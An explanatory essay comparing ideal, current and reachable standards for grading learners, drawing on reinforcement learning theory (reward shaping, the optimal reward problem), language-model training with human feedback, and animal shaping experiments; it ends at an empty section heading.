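# Should feedback aim at the learner's next reachable step or at ideal behaviour?

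## What a grade can be measured against

Feedback is information about a learner's behaviour that changes what the learner does next. Teachers give it to pupils as marks and comments, animal trainers give it as food, and AI companies give it to language models as numerical scores, which a training program uses to make small changes to the model. The grader, who gives the feedback, can be a person or a model.

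A grader has to compare the behaviour with something. One piano teacher compares a beginner's playing with a concert performance. Another compares it with last week's lesson, and a third with how well this pupil will ever play the piece, given her hands and practice time. All three can hear the same performance and give it different marks. Psychologists and educators have long asked which of them teaches best. The question now matters for AI too, because developers use human grades to train their models. It matters most for a *limited learner*, one that cannot reach ideal behaviour because it has too little memory, planning ability, data or training time.

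### Three acts and their grades

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example in which the standard of comparison decides whether an act earns praise or punishment. A learner faces one situation and can choose a poor, middle or top act, worth, for illustration, 0, 5 and 10. It almost always picks the poor act. When it tries the middle act, a grader who compares this with the top act gives −5, while a grader who compares it with the learner's usual behaviour gives +5. If the learner later adopts the top act and then slips back to the middle one, both graders give −5, because its usual behaviour is now the same as the best behaviour.

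Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning about learning from rewards, has exact terms for these ideas. A *policy* is the learner's rule for choosing acts, usually a set of probabilities for each situation. Here it might give the poor act a probability of 98% and each of the others 1%. A *reward* is the number the learner receives immediately for a single act. The *value* of a situation is the total reward to expect from there on if the learner follows a given policy (later rewards often count for somewhat less). If the choice has no later consequences, the value here is 0.98 × 0 + 0.01 × 5 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.15. The *advantage* of an act is how much better it is than what the policy obtains on average in the same situation. It is written A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the value of situation s and Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect from taking act a there and following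 the policy afterwards. The middle act has an advantage of 5 − 0.15 = 4.85, which rounds to the +5 in the example.

An act's advantage changes as the learner improves. The middle act's advantage turns negative once the value of the situation exceeds 5, for instance when the learner picks the top act more than half the time and the poor act otherwise. The top act's advantage shrinks towards zero as the learner adopts it, so a grader who follows this measure gradually stops praising what the learner already does. MacGlashan and colleagues found that people's grades do shift with the learner's behaviour.

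Three standards follow from these terms. Under the *ideal standard*, a grader judges an act by how well it fits the best possible behaviour. Under the *current standard*, the grader judges whether the act improves on what the learner does now. Under the *reachable standard*, the grader judges how well the act serves the best behaviour that this learner can attain after training. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) surveys learning algorithms built around the ideal and current standards. TAMER treats a human grade as the value of the act under a fixed policy that the trainer wants. COACH, which MacGlashan and colleagues introduced, treats the grade as the act's advantage over the learner's present policy.

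A grader can also mark an act right or wrong. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) call this policy feedback. The trainer gives 1 if the act is the one their target policy would choose and 0 if not, so a middling act earns no more than a poor one.

| Grade | Poor act (0) | Middle act (5) | Top act (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
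| Ideal standard | −10 | −5 | 0 |
| Current standard, while the learner picks the poor act | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Current standard, once the learner picks the top act | −10 | −5 | 0 |
| Right or wrong | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ideal and current standards look further apart than they are because their grades have opposite signs. While the learner still picks the poor act, the ideal grades are 10 points below the current grades in every column, so the acts rank in the same order under both. Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the general rule that, in a widely used family of methods, subtracting the same number from every grade in a situation leaves the average update unchanged.

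Suppose the learner keeps a preference score for each act and turns the scores into probabilities. After each try, it raises the chosen act's score by the grade times one minus that act's probability, and lowers each other act's score by the grade times that other act's probability. A negative grade reverses these changes. In 100 tries, the learner picks the poor act 98 times and the other two once each. Under the ideal standard, the single try of the middle act lowers that act's score by 4.95, but the 98 tries of the poor act, graded −10 each, raise it by 9.8, for a net gain of 4.85. Under the current standard, the net gain is also 4.85, but nearly all of it comes from the single try of the middle act. The two standards differ in noise. Under the ideal standard, a learner that gets only a handful of tries may receive the −5 and little of the offsetting gain.

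Shah and colleagues proved that a variant of COACH converges whether the trainer's consistent grades stand for immediate reward, for right and wrong, or for advantage. In the proof for right-or-wrong grades, they assume that the algorithm comes close to the best policy for those grades, which amounts to assuming that the learner can do nearly everything the grader wants. So we can't conclude from this result that the standard matters little for a limited learner, even with enough feedback.

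### The reachable standard needs a forecast

In the three-act example, MacGlashan and colleagues assume that the learner already behaves optimally in every other situation, which keeps the worth of each act fixed. Without that assumption, the worth of an act can depend on the learner's skill. Suppose the top act yields 10 if the learner then succeeds at a difficult follow-up, and −10 if it fails. The act is still worth 10 for an ideal learner, which never fails. For a learner that succeeds 60% of the time, it is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, which is less than the middle act's 5. This changes the order of the acts, and adding the same amount to every grade cannot restore it. The top and middle acts are worth the same when the learner succeeds 75% of the time.

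The grade depends on which success rate the grader assumes. The ideal standard uses 100%. The current standard uses today's rate, perhaps 30%, at which the top act is worth −4. The reachable standard uses the rate after training, which nobody has yet observed, so it must be forecast. If the forecast is 60%, the middle act is the best this learner will attain, so it scores 0 and the top act scores −3. If the forecast is 90%, the top act will be worth 8, so it scores 0 and the middle act scores −3. Two graders who agree on ideal behaviour and on what the learner just did can therefore give opposite advice because they expect different results from the next months of training.

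The forecast can also be self-fulfilling. If the learner gets better at the follow-up only by attempting it, a grader who expects a 60% success rate and discourages the top act removes the practice that might have raised the rate to 90%. This is why the definition refers to an act that *serves* the best attainable behaviour, because an act with a worse expected result today can still lead to that behaviour.

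Graders seem to make forecasts of this kind anyway. Zhang and colleagues describe value-like feedback as a rating of the present decision against "some forecast of future behavior". Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by imagining how it will continue, so a hopeful grader and a pessimistic one can prefer opposite drafts. They propose reading human preferences as *regret*, which they define as the value of the situation under the best policy minus the value the step obtains when the policy that produced the answer continues from it. In the follow-up example at 60%, leaving aside a penalty term in their formula, the top act has a regret of 10 − 2 = 8 and the middle act 10 − 5 = 5. The middle act is therefore preferred, even though regret is measured against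 ideal behaviour, because each act is valued by its realistic continuation. Kim and colleagues report better results on mathematics and preference benchmarks when training models this way, which is decent evidence for the method but rather indirect evidence about how graders think.

*Bounded optimality*, the subject of *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, is an older formal idea close to the reachable standard. It means the best that any program can do on a given machine in a given environment. This accounts for the machine's limits, but the reachable standard must also account for the limits of training, which would not always find a program that the machine could run.

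There are some rough ways to forecast how well a language model will perform after reinforcement learning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compares the share of test problems that a model solves in at least one of several attempts, before and after reinforcement learning, and finds that models that start higher generally end higher. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), early training results on mathematics were enough to estimate the rest of the run. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates the ceiling on performance by fitting an S-shaped curve to each run. Across ten runs of a very small model (20 million parameters), the estimated ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47, and the model's error on ordinary text before reinforcement learning accounted for 90% of the variation. The forecasts are most precise for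 models too small to be deployed, because larger models didn't get close enough to their ceilings for a fit, which would have taken roughly ten times the computation per run.

Whether a behaviour is within a model's reach depends partly on the rewards used in training. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter model produced a target behaviour 3.9% of the time before reinforcement learning, while a version with suitable prior fine-tuning produced it 26.6% of the time. With rewards for partial progress, both ended above 85%. With rewards only for full success, the fine-tuned version still learned the behaviour, but the original did not.

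### How feedback trains a language model

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the method that turned such predictors into assistants, took its standard form with OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022. Lambert gives the amount of data used at each stage. Developers first trained the model on about 10,000 example answers, most of them written by people. People then compared the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts and picked the better ones. The developers used these choices to train a *reward model*, a second network that scores any answer. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Later methods have many more stages, and much of the training now uses tasks whose answers a program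 can check, but comparisons remain the usual way to capture what people prefer.

The reward model is trained on the assumption that a person prefers answer i to answer j with probability σ(r_i − r_j), where the r's are the scores and σ is a curve that turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Lambert stresses that only differences matter, so scores of 5 and 0 give the same probability, about 99%, as scores of 1,005 and 1,000. Comparing the middle act with the poor act can therefore establish which is better, but not how far either falls short of the ideal.

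The algorithm then sets its own zero point. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, the model writes several answers to one prompt and the algorithm grades each against the group's average. If four answers are worth 0, 0, 0 and 5, the average is 1.25 and the middle act, worth 5, gets +3.75. Later in training the four might be worth 10, 10, 10 and 5, and the middle act gets −3.75. (GRPO also divides by the spread of the scores, which does not affect the sign.) Grading against the average applies the current standard whether the human graders were strict or lenient, as long as they ranked the answers in the same order. The human standard matters where it changes that order, as in the follow-up example, where a grader must choose between an ambitious answer that the model may botch and a modest one that it can finish.

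A score changes a language model directly, whereas a pupil decides how to respond to a mark. She may work harder, lower her aims, or conclude that the teacher is unfair and ignore it. Reactions like these may be part of why feedback to people has such uneven effects. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) pooled 607 measured effects and found that feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but more than a third of the interventions lowered it. When a language model is trained, the algorithm subtracts an average from each answer's score, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the answer more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative. Harsh grades do not discourage the model in the way they discourage a child, but a mistaken grade still changes it, because the model cannot dismiss the grade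 as unfair. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, which further limits what the learner can reach.

### Four choices that the question runs together

People who ask whether to aim at the next step or at the ideal often have different decisions in mind. They may mean which *tasks* to set, such as whether to put the learner in the three-act situation or in an easier one first. They may mean the *standard*, which is what the grader counts as good in that situation. They may mean how to *credit partial success*, which is separate from the standard because a grader who holds to the ideal can give the poor act −10 and the middle act −5, or can mark both simply wrong. Or they may mean which *model answers* to show, the top act or something nearer to what the learner already does.

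Evidence about one of these does not settle another. The zone of proximal development, the idea that pupils learn most from tasks they can manage only with help, concerns tasks and assistance, so a teacher who accepts it can still mark the work as strictly as she likes. Some reward models score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Lambert notes that the labels for such models tend to record whether a step is correct, not whether the solution is on the right path, so this is partial credit under an ideal standard rather than leniency. Model answers also vary in how close they are to what the learner would write itself. Tülu 3, an open language model, was first trained on about a million examples, drawn largely from other strong models. DeepSeek prepared its R1 model with more than 100,000 filtered samples from an earlier version trained by reinforcement learning, and these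 are much closer to the learner's own writing.

Changing one of these choices can also have the same effect as changing another, which makes experiments hard to interpret. In the 7-billion-parameter experiment, the model that failed under all-or-nothing rewards succeeded with either partial credit or better preparation, while the target behaviour stayed the same. When a learner makes no progress under a strict grader, the standard may be too high, but the tasks may equally be too hard, the credit too coarse or the examples too few.

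## Mathematical results on rewarding a limited learner

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

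Adding rewards for progress, a form of *shaping*, gives partial credit to a learner that cannot yet do the whole task. Computer scientists worked out how to give this credit without changing which behaviour is best. A less obvious question is whether the reward that describes a task is also the one that makes a limited learner do best at it.

### A bonus that circling cannot collect

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the bicycle problem to four positions in a row, followed by a goal. The rider loses 1 point for each move between positions and earns 100 for the move into the goal, so riding straight from position 1 earns −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97. If each forward move between positions earns an extra 3 points, the rider gains 2 points by moving forward and still loses 1 by moving back. A rider who goes back and forth therefore gains 1 point every two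 moves, indefinitely.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its *potential*. When the learner moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward that comes one step later. In Klassen's example γ is 1, the four positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9. A move forward still earns 3 extra points, but a move back now loses 3. Going back and forth costs 2 points, just as it did without any bonus.

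On the straight path, the bonuses are (3 − 0) + (6 − 3) + (9 − 6) + (9 − 9) = 9. In this telescoping sum, each middle potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the last and the first remain. The path's total rises from 97 to 106. A rider who goes back once makes two more moves, and that path's total rises from 95 to 104. Every path from position 1 to the goal gains the same 9 points, so the paths keep their order.

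With discounting, the bonuses over T steps add up to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), where s_0 is the first situation and s_T the last. If γ is 0.9, the bonuses for the first three moves are 2.7, 2.4 and 2.1, which count as 2.7, 2.16 and 1.701 at the start. They sum to 6.561, which is 0.9³ × 9. If the goal keeps its potential of 9, the final sum depends on how many moves the rider took, so the bonuses give an extra reward for arriving early. Setting the goal's potential to 0 prevents this. The last move then has a bonus of −9, which counts as −6.561, and the bonuses on any path from position 1 to the goal sum to 0. In tasks that never end, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to 0 as long as the potentials are bounded.

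Ng and colleagues also proved that this form is necessary if the designer wants to preserve the best policies without knowing how acts lead to situations or what the task rewards, as Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. A designer who knows the task has more freedom, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that are harmless in a given task. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a bonus for reaching a milestone can do harm even if the learner can collect it only once. For example, a rider who loses 1 point per move but gets 20 points once for passing a landmark will accept a detour of up to 19 moves.

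### The three standards as potentials

A designer may use any potential, but Klassen notes a natural choice is an estimate of each situation's value under the best policy. If the estimate is exact, the average reward for an act, including the bonus, equals that act's advantage over the best policy. This gives the ideal standard, under which the best act gets 0 and every other act gets less. Using the value this learner will obtain after training gives the reachable standard, and using the value it obtains now gives the current standard.

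All three potentials, if they stay fixed, leave the ranking of complete policies unchanged. This may seem to contradict the follow-up example, where the ideal and reachable standards ranked taking the middle act, worth 5, and trying the follow-up, for 10 or −10, in opposite orders. The table shows the two potentials' grades for a learner who will succeed 60% of the time after training.

| Potential | Middle act | Top act | Follow-up, on average | Top act and follow-up together |
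|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value for an ideal learner | −5 | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| Value for this learner at 60% | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 |

Under both potentials, the middle act is 3 points ahead when the follow-up grades are included, so a learner that adds up all its grades will prefer it. The ideal standard gives the ambitious act a high first grade and then heavy penalties for the failures that follow, whereas the reachable standard gives it a low grade from the start. A learner that responds only to the first grade will therefore choose the wrong act under the ideal standard.

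The same reasoning applies to a learner that plans a few steps ahead. Over d steps the bonuses telescope to γ^d Φ(s_d) − Φ(s_0), so the learner compares plans by the rewards within those d steps plus the discounted potential of the state where each plan ends. That potential substitutes for the later rewards, which the learner cannot foresee, and it can be seriously misleading if it assumes ideal play from that state on.

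Another complication is that the current standard's potential changes as the learner improves. Bahrpeyma describes an extension of the proof to changing potentials, in which each bonus uses the old potential for the situation the learner leaves and the new one for the situation it enters. But he warns that the guarantee does not carry over to the original task when the potential depends on the learner's own policy or estimates.

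### When the learner stops short of the best policy

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed how these bonuses affect learning. Q-learning, a common algorithm, keeps a table estimating the total reward to expect from each action in each situation. After every step, it adds the reward it just received to the best estimate for the next situation, then moves its estimate for the action it took part of the way towards that sum. Wiewiora compared a learner that gets the bonuses with one that gets none but starts with Φ(s) added to all its estimates for situation s.

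Suppose both learners move from a position with potential 3 to one with potential 6, with a reward of −1 for the move and no discounting. The first learner gets a bonus of 3 and its estimates all start at zero, so it computes a difference of −1 + 3 + 0 − 0 = 2. The other learner gets no bonus but starts with estimates of 3 and 6, so it computes −1 + 6 − 3 = 2. Their corrections are equal, and by induction they stay equal as long as the two learners have the same experiences. Most common rules for choosing acts depend only on the differences between estimates within a situation, and with such a rule the two learners also behave identically.

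A potential-based bonus is therefore like advice given to the learner before its first try. Experience corrects bad advice, but this may take a very long time. Wiewiora notes that a learner whose starting estimates are too low may need time exponential in the size of the task to reach the goal even once. If the task has no randomness, optimistic estimates reduce this to polynomial time. Müller and Kudenko (2025) derived a related result, that adding a constant to the whole potential can make the shaping more effective even though it doesn't change how the potential ranks states.

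Klassen points out that shaping preserves near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones, since the bonus shifts every policy's total reward by the same amount. For a limited learner, this matters more than the guarantee about optimal policies. A learner that stops 2 points short of the best without the bonus would still be 2 points short if it stopped at the same policy with the bonus. But the theorem doesn't indicate where the learner will stop.

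*When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) studied a trading game with a known exact solution, so the true best value could serve as the potential. The learner was a neural network trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. With the bonus included, the average reward for each act was highest exactly when the act was optimal. The researchers trained five pairs of networks, one in each pair with the bonus and one without. The bonus raised the average payoff by 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14, and helped in three of the five pairs. Five pairs are too few to rule out a useful benefit, but grading acts perfectly against ideal behaviour clearly did not guarantee success. The bonus also made the reward per step about 75% more variable, and such noise can slow learning. In a grid world in *RECREG* (2026), a potential-based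 bonus made one learning algorithm settle on a worse policy and made another collapse to the safest policy, which earned nothing.

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) reported a more severe failure in PPO learners that had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The learners also had three artificial needs, for new views, for picking things up and for opening doors, which grew over time. Reducing these needs earned a bonus on top of the task reward. This bonus also telescopes, so its total over an attempt cannot exceed 0.75, the level at which the needs start. It leaves out the discount factor, so it does not quite have the form that Ng and colleagues require. When Metoyer added a button that reset all three needs to zero, only 2 of 80 training runs solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 without the button.

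The learners had little to gain from pressing the button instead of going to the goal. A learner that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75. On each of 200 layouts, Metoyer found a route to the goal that earned at least 1.46, pressing the button once or twice on the way. The trained learners earned about 0.7. Their choices remained close to random, and when the needs grew slowly they pressed the button less often than a random player would. Metoyer concludes that PPO failed to learn the task, which is a safer interpretation than saying it learned to cheat.

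The button kept the needs low, so picking up the key or opening the door probably earned little bonus. This can't fully explain the failures, because learners with no bonus did better. In one setting, 11 of 20 runs succeeded with the task reward alone, compared with 1 of 20 with the bonus and the button. When each press also carried a penalty of 0.1, all 20 runs succeeded, but with a penalty of 0.01 only 3 did. Checking that the best policy under a reward is the right one is therefore not enough to predict what a learner will do.

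### The optimal reward problem

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, gave up the requirement that the best policy stay the same. They separate the designer's reward, which measures success, from the reward that the learner pursues. Let J(R, θ) be the amount of the designer's reward that a learner with limits θ collects on average while it pursues the reward R. The *optimal reward problem* is to find

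R* = arg max J(R, θ), over all candidate rewards R.

If the designer's own reward is one of the candidates, R* does at least as well as that reward, by definition. Sorg and colleagues conjectured that R* never does better for an unlimited learner, which can pursue the designer's reward perfectly. They ran five experiments to find out when it does better for limited learners.

Two of their experiments use a grid of nine squares, arranged as three dead-end corridors. A bird looks for a worm at the end of one corridor. When it eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer's reward is 1 for each worm eaten. In the version that tests memory, the bird sees a worm only when it is on the same square, and it cannot keep track of which corridors it has already checked. It can plan as far ahead as it likes, but it models the world as if what it currently sees were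 all there is to know.

The altered reward combines eating with *recency*, a bonus that grows with the time since the bird last took the same action on the same square. Sorg and colleagues simulated the bird with many different weightings and counted the worms it ate. The best weighting was 0.989 for recency and 0.147 for eating.

| Learner | Worms eaten per step |
|---|---|
| Pursues the designer's reward | 0.0000086 |
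| Acts at random | 0.0060 |
| Pursues the best altered reward | 0.0745 |
| Unbounded: remembers where it has looked | 0.1153 |

At these rates, over the 200,000 steps of a trial, the bird that pursued only worms would eat roughly 2, far fewer than the 1,200 for one that moved at random. With the altered reward, it kept revisiting the corridors, which is a decent substitute for remembering them, and would eat roughly 14,900, about 65% of the unbounded learner's 23,100. The recency bonus never fades, so this learner never stops exploring. A bonus that only sped up learning, with the final policy still determined by the designer's reward, could not have achieved this.

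In the planning experiment, the bird sees everything but can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. A bird that looks zero steps ahead acts at random whatever the reward. A bird that looks at least eight steps ahead can foresee a meal even from the farthest squares, and for that bird no other reward works better than the designer's. The altered reward helped most at intermediate depths, where in some cases it helped as much as at least two extra steps of planning.

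A learner with a different limit needed a different reward. In a "dark room" version, the bird could not tell two squares in the middle of the grid apart. With the designer's reward, it kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, because its faulty model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side, and it ate 0.0138 worms per step. Sorg and colleagues then added a penalty for being where the bird's model predicted badly, along with a small reward for unfamiliar acts. The bird went around the room and ate 0.0895 worms per step, close to the 0.0903 of the best policy that avoids the room. In another world, where a fan blew the bird back, the reward tuned for the dark room gave 0.0782, almost as much as the 0.0806 from a reward tuned for that world.

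The detour is a good example of the reachable standard, because a grader thinking only of ideal navigators would see it as a waste of time. But the experiments probably show the method at its best. Sorg and colleagues built four of the five test worlds themselves to expose particular limits, and chose reward components that they expected to help with those limits. The fifth was a standard problem, swinging up a two-jointed arm, where a bonus for height helped at every level of detail in the learner's estimates except the coarsest.

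Their work also extends bounded optimality by letting the designer choose the reward together with the program's settings. They call the combination that best serves the designer's own goal the boundedly optimal agent.

### Demonstrations that the learner cannot copy

A similar problem arises when the teacher shows model answers and gives no grades. *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) studies a learner that watches demonstrations and tries to match how often the teacher collects each kind of object. Stars are worth 1.0 and pluses 0.9, so the best policy is to collect stars. But the learner has its own constraints, such as avoiding certain coloured squares, which lie next to the stars.

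If the learner cannot match the demonstration, it chooses the closest behaviour that its constraints allow, which is often not the most valuable. Suppose a star is worth 1 and a plus 0.9. The teacher collects 10 stars, but the learner can collect at most 1 star or 9 pluses, or a proportional mixture of the two. Its nearest imitation is to collect one star, worth 1. If the teacher had collected 9 pluses instead, the learner could have copied that exactly and earned 8.1. Tschiatschek and colleagues define the value of learner-aware teaching as the difference in reward between the best policy the learner can follow and its nearest imitation of the ideal. They prove that this value is never negative for a teacher who knows the constraints exactly.

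In the experiments, a learner without constraints earned about 8 whether the teacher demonstrated the ideal policy or took the learner's constraints into account. Four learners with increasing constraints earned between 0.00 and 0.01 when the teacher demonstrated the ideal policy, and 7.20, 4.86, 3.15 and 1.30 when the teacher took their constraints into account. The near-zero scores depend on the layout, which puts the obstacles right beside the most valuable objects, and on a learner that imitates without knowing what the objects are worth.

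A teacher who does not know the learner's constraints can generally do no better than demonstrate the ideal, unless the teacher can watch how the learner responds. Tschiatschek and colleagues tested two methods that adjust the demonstration after each round. Both did nearly as well as a teacher with full knowledge, and both beat a cautious teacher who assumed that every possible constraint applied, which shows that underestimating a learner also led to worse results.

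### How much experience shaping saves

Some learners could reach ideal behaviour but do not get enough practice. For them, it is useful to know how much practice a good hint can save. Bahrpeyma notes that theorists have said much less about this than about whether shaping preserves the best policy.

In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) analysed a learner that has a rough estimate of each situation's value under the best policy. They assume that the true value is never more than β times the estimate. Their algorithm uses the estimate to decide how much to explore each situation and to cap the value the learner assigns to it, rather than adding the estimate to the reward as Ng and colleagues do. Suppose the best route through a maze is worth 10 and the estimate for everything on the left is 2. If β is 1.5, nothing on the left can be worth more than 3, so the learner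 can ignore that side after a few tries. If β is 6, the left might be worth 12, so the learner has to search it. Gupta and colleagues prove that most of the trial and error needed for learning then depends on the number of situations that the estimate cannot rule out, which may be far smaller than the total.

The simulations fit the theory. The hint helped most in a maze with a long useless corridor, and much less in one where every path led towards the goal anyway. Moderate errors made little difference, but large ones slowed learning in mazes with few routes.

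*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) contains a proof for a toy problem whose size depends on two numbers, n₁ and n₂. Without help, the learner needs at least 2^n₁ − 1 units of experience. With a bonus for exploring, it needs n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2). With both that bonus and a shaping reward that marks the best act after a first success, it needs at most n₁ + n₂ + 2. For n₁ = 20 and n₂ = 10, these come to 1,048,575, 640 and 32. Most of the reduction comes from the exploration bonus, because this kind of shaping can't start until the learner has succeeded once.

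### From small worlds to large models

The bird ate over 8,000 times as many worms when its reward differed from its designer's goal, so a learner does not always do best by pursuing exactly what its designer wants. This result comes from one small world, and it cannot show how often such cases arise in the training of a language model, or how large the effect would be.

The proofs carry over only in part. The theorem of Ng and colleagues covers a bonus added to a separate task reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model usually replaces the task reward, so the theorem does not apply. A separate task reward exists when a program can check the result, as with mathematical proofs in the language Lean. But nobody knows the true value of a half-finished proof, so *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses the potential-based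 form only as a model of what good rewards for single steps look like, without claiming its guarantee. Wiewiora's equivalence is also unreliable for neural networks, because correcting one estimate changes many others.

GRPO grades each answer against the average for its prompt, which can cancel out potential-based bonuses. If the potential is 0 at the end of every answer and there is no discounting, the bonuses telescope and add the same number to the score of every answer to a prompt. Subtracting the average removes this number, so the bonuses have no effect unless the algorithm credits individual steps, as some methods for training reasoning do.

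Sorg and colleagues' search is harder to transfer. They had to simulate the learner with every candidate reward, which takes little computation on nine squares but an enormous amount for a frontier model. Developers could search with small models, but the best reward depended on the kind of limit, and the benefit disappeared once the bird could plan eight steps ahead. A reward that suits a small model may therefore be useless or harmful for a larger one. The same model may also have no relevant limits in school arithmetic but severe ones in a month-long software project, so the case for altering its reward would differ from task to task.

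## Shaping experiments with animals and people

Animal trainers were adapting rewards to learners' limits long before computer scientists had a theory of it. In 1943 the American psychologist B. F. Skinner and two colleagues tried to teach a pigeon to bowl by knocking a small wooden ball towards toy pins with a sideways swipe of its beak. They planned to give it food for its first swipe, but it never swiped. When they got tired of waiting, they rewarded anything remotely like a swipe, at first perhaps only a look at the ball, and then movements closer and closer to a proper swipe. Skinner later recalled that within minutes the ball was bouncing off the walls of the box.

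### Successive approximations

Skinner's method, shaping by *successive approximations*, relies on *reinforcement*, which means rewarding an act so that the learner does it more often. The trainer first rewards whichever of the animal's existing behaviours is closest to the target, until that behaviour becomes frequent. Each repetition is slightly different, and some come closer to the target than others. The trainer then raises the *criterion*, the minimum that earns a reward, so that only the closer attempts qualify. When those become frequent, the trainer raises the criterion again.

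The rat experiment in *Previous experience with delays affects delay discounting in animal model of ADHD* began with typical shaping. The trainers gave thirsty rats water for going near a lever, then only for touching it, and finally only for pressing it. By the third day all the rats pressed it steadily.

Withholding the reward for an earlier step gives the animal a reason to try something else and makes its behaviour more variable, so the trainer has more responses to choose from. Eckerman (1969), in *Variability of response location for pigeons responding under continuous reinforcement*, found that pigeons pecked in a narrower range of places when every peck earned food than when only some or none did. Stahlman, Roberts and Blaisdell (2010) describe a similar result for bar presses, which varied more in length when food was less likely. The extra variation may not be towards the target,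 so the trainer still has to choose which responses to reward.

Waiting for the finished act fails because a reward can strengthen an act only after it has occurred. Chickens are easy to train to peck at an object, Macmillan's *Shaping a Response* points out, because they peck at things anyway. *Empirically validating a computational model of automatic behavior shaping* (Berardi, Lan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect of an easier criterion. Students had to find an invisible circle on a computer screen by clicking. The circle covered about 1.5% of the screen, so somebody clicking at random would need 66 clicks on average to hit it, and would have a 47% chance of missing it 50 times in a row. At the start of each trial, though, a click anywhere in a larger circle earned a pleasant tone. The larger circle covered 24% of the screen, so a random clicker would hit it about once in four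 clicks.

Shaping combines the ideal standard with the current one. The trainer judges attempts by how close they come to the finished act, but uses the learner's present behaviour to decide how close an attempt must come to earn a reward.

### A rule for raising the criterion

Most trainers decide by eye when to raise the criterion. Two trainers may therefore treat the same animal quite differently, and other researchers can't easily repeat what either of them did. *Percentile schedules*, which the psychologist John Platt developed in the 1970s, replace this judgement with a rule. In 1994 Galbicka, in *Shaping in the 21st century*, recommended them for use outside the laboratory, because they standardise the criterion across learners and trainers but still fit it to each individual. The trainer chooses how many recent responses to compare, m, and what share of responses to reward, w, and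 then repeats four steps:

1. Rank the learner's last m scores from lowest to highest.
2. Take the score at rank k = (m + 1)(1 − w) as the criterion.
3. Reward the next response if it beats the criterion.
4. Add the new score to the list and drop the oldest.

Suppose a dog is learning to stay still, and its last ten attempts lasted 18, 12, 21, 15, 26, 14, 20, 30, 17 and 23 seconds. The trainer wants to reward 4 attempts in 11, or about 36%, so k = 11 × 7/11 = 7. From lowest to highest, the scores are 12, 14, 15, 17, 18, 20, 21, 23, 26 and 30, so the criterion is the seventh, 21. The dog now stays for 24 seconds and gets a treat. The 24 replaces the oldest score, 18, which raises the criterion to 23. If the dog's next attempt lasts 22 seconds, it earns nothing, although it would have earned a treat one attempt earlier.

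Ten old scores leave eleven places where a new one can fall: below the lowest, above the highest, or in one of the nine gaps between them. If the dog's skill is not changing and its attempts are independent, all eleven places are equally likely. Four of them lie above the seventh score, so the chance of a treat is 4 in 11, however long the attempts last. If every attempt lasts twice as long after some months of practice, the criterion will be 42 seconds and the chance will be the same. By then, a criterion fixed at 21 seconds would earn the dog a treat on every attempt, but one fixed at 42 from the start would have earned it none in the first ten. While the dog is improving, it beats the criterion more than 36% of the time, and the criterion rises as its scores do.

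The criterion also drops when the learner gets worse. If the dog's attempts become half as long, an 11-second attempt will earn a treat, so some practitioners set a minimum criterion. GRPO, which grades a language model's answers against their group average, has a similar weakness, because a poor answer scores well if the rest of its group is worse.

### Large steps and small steps

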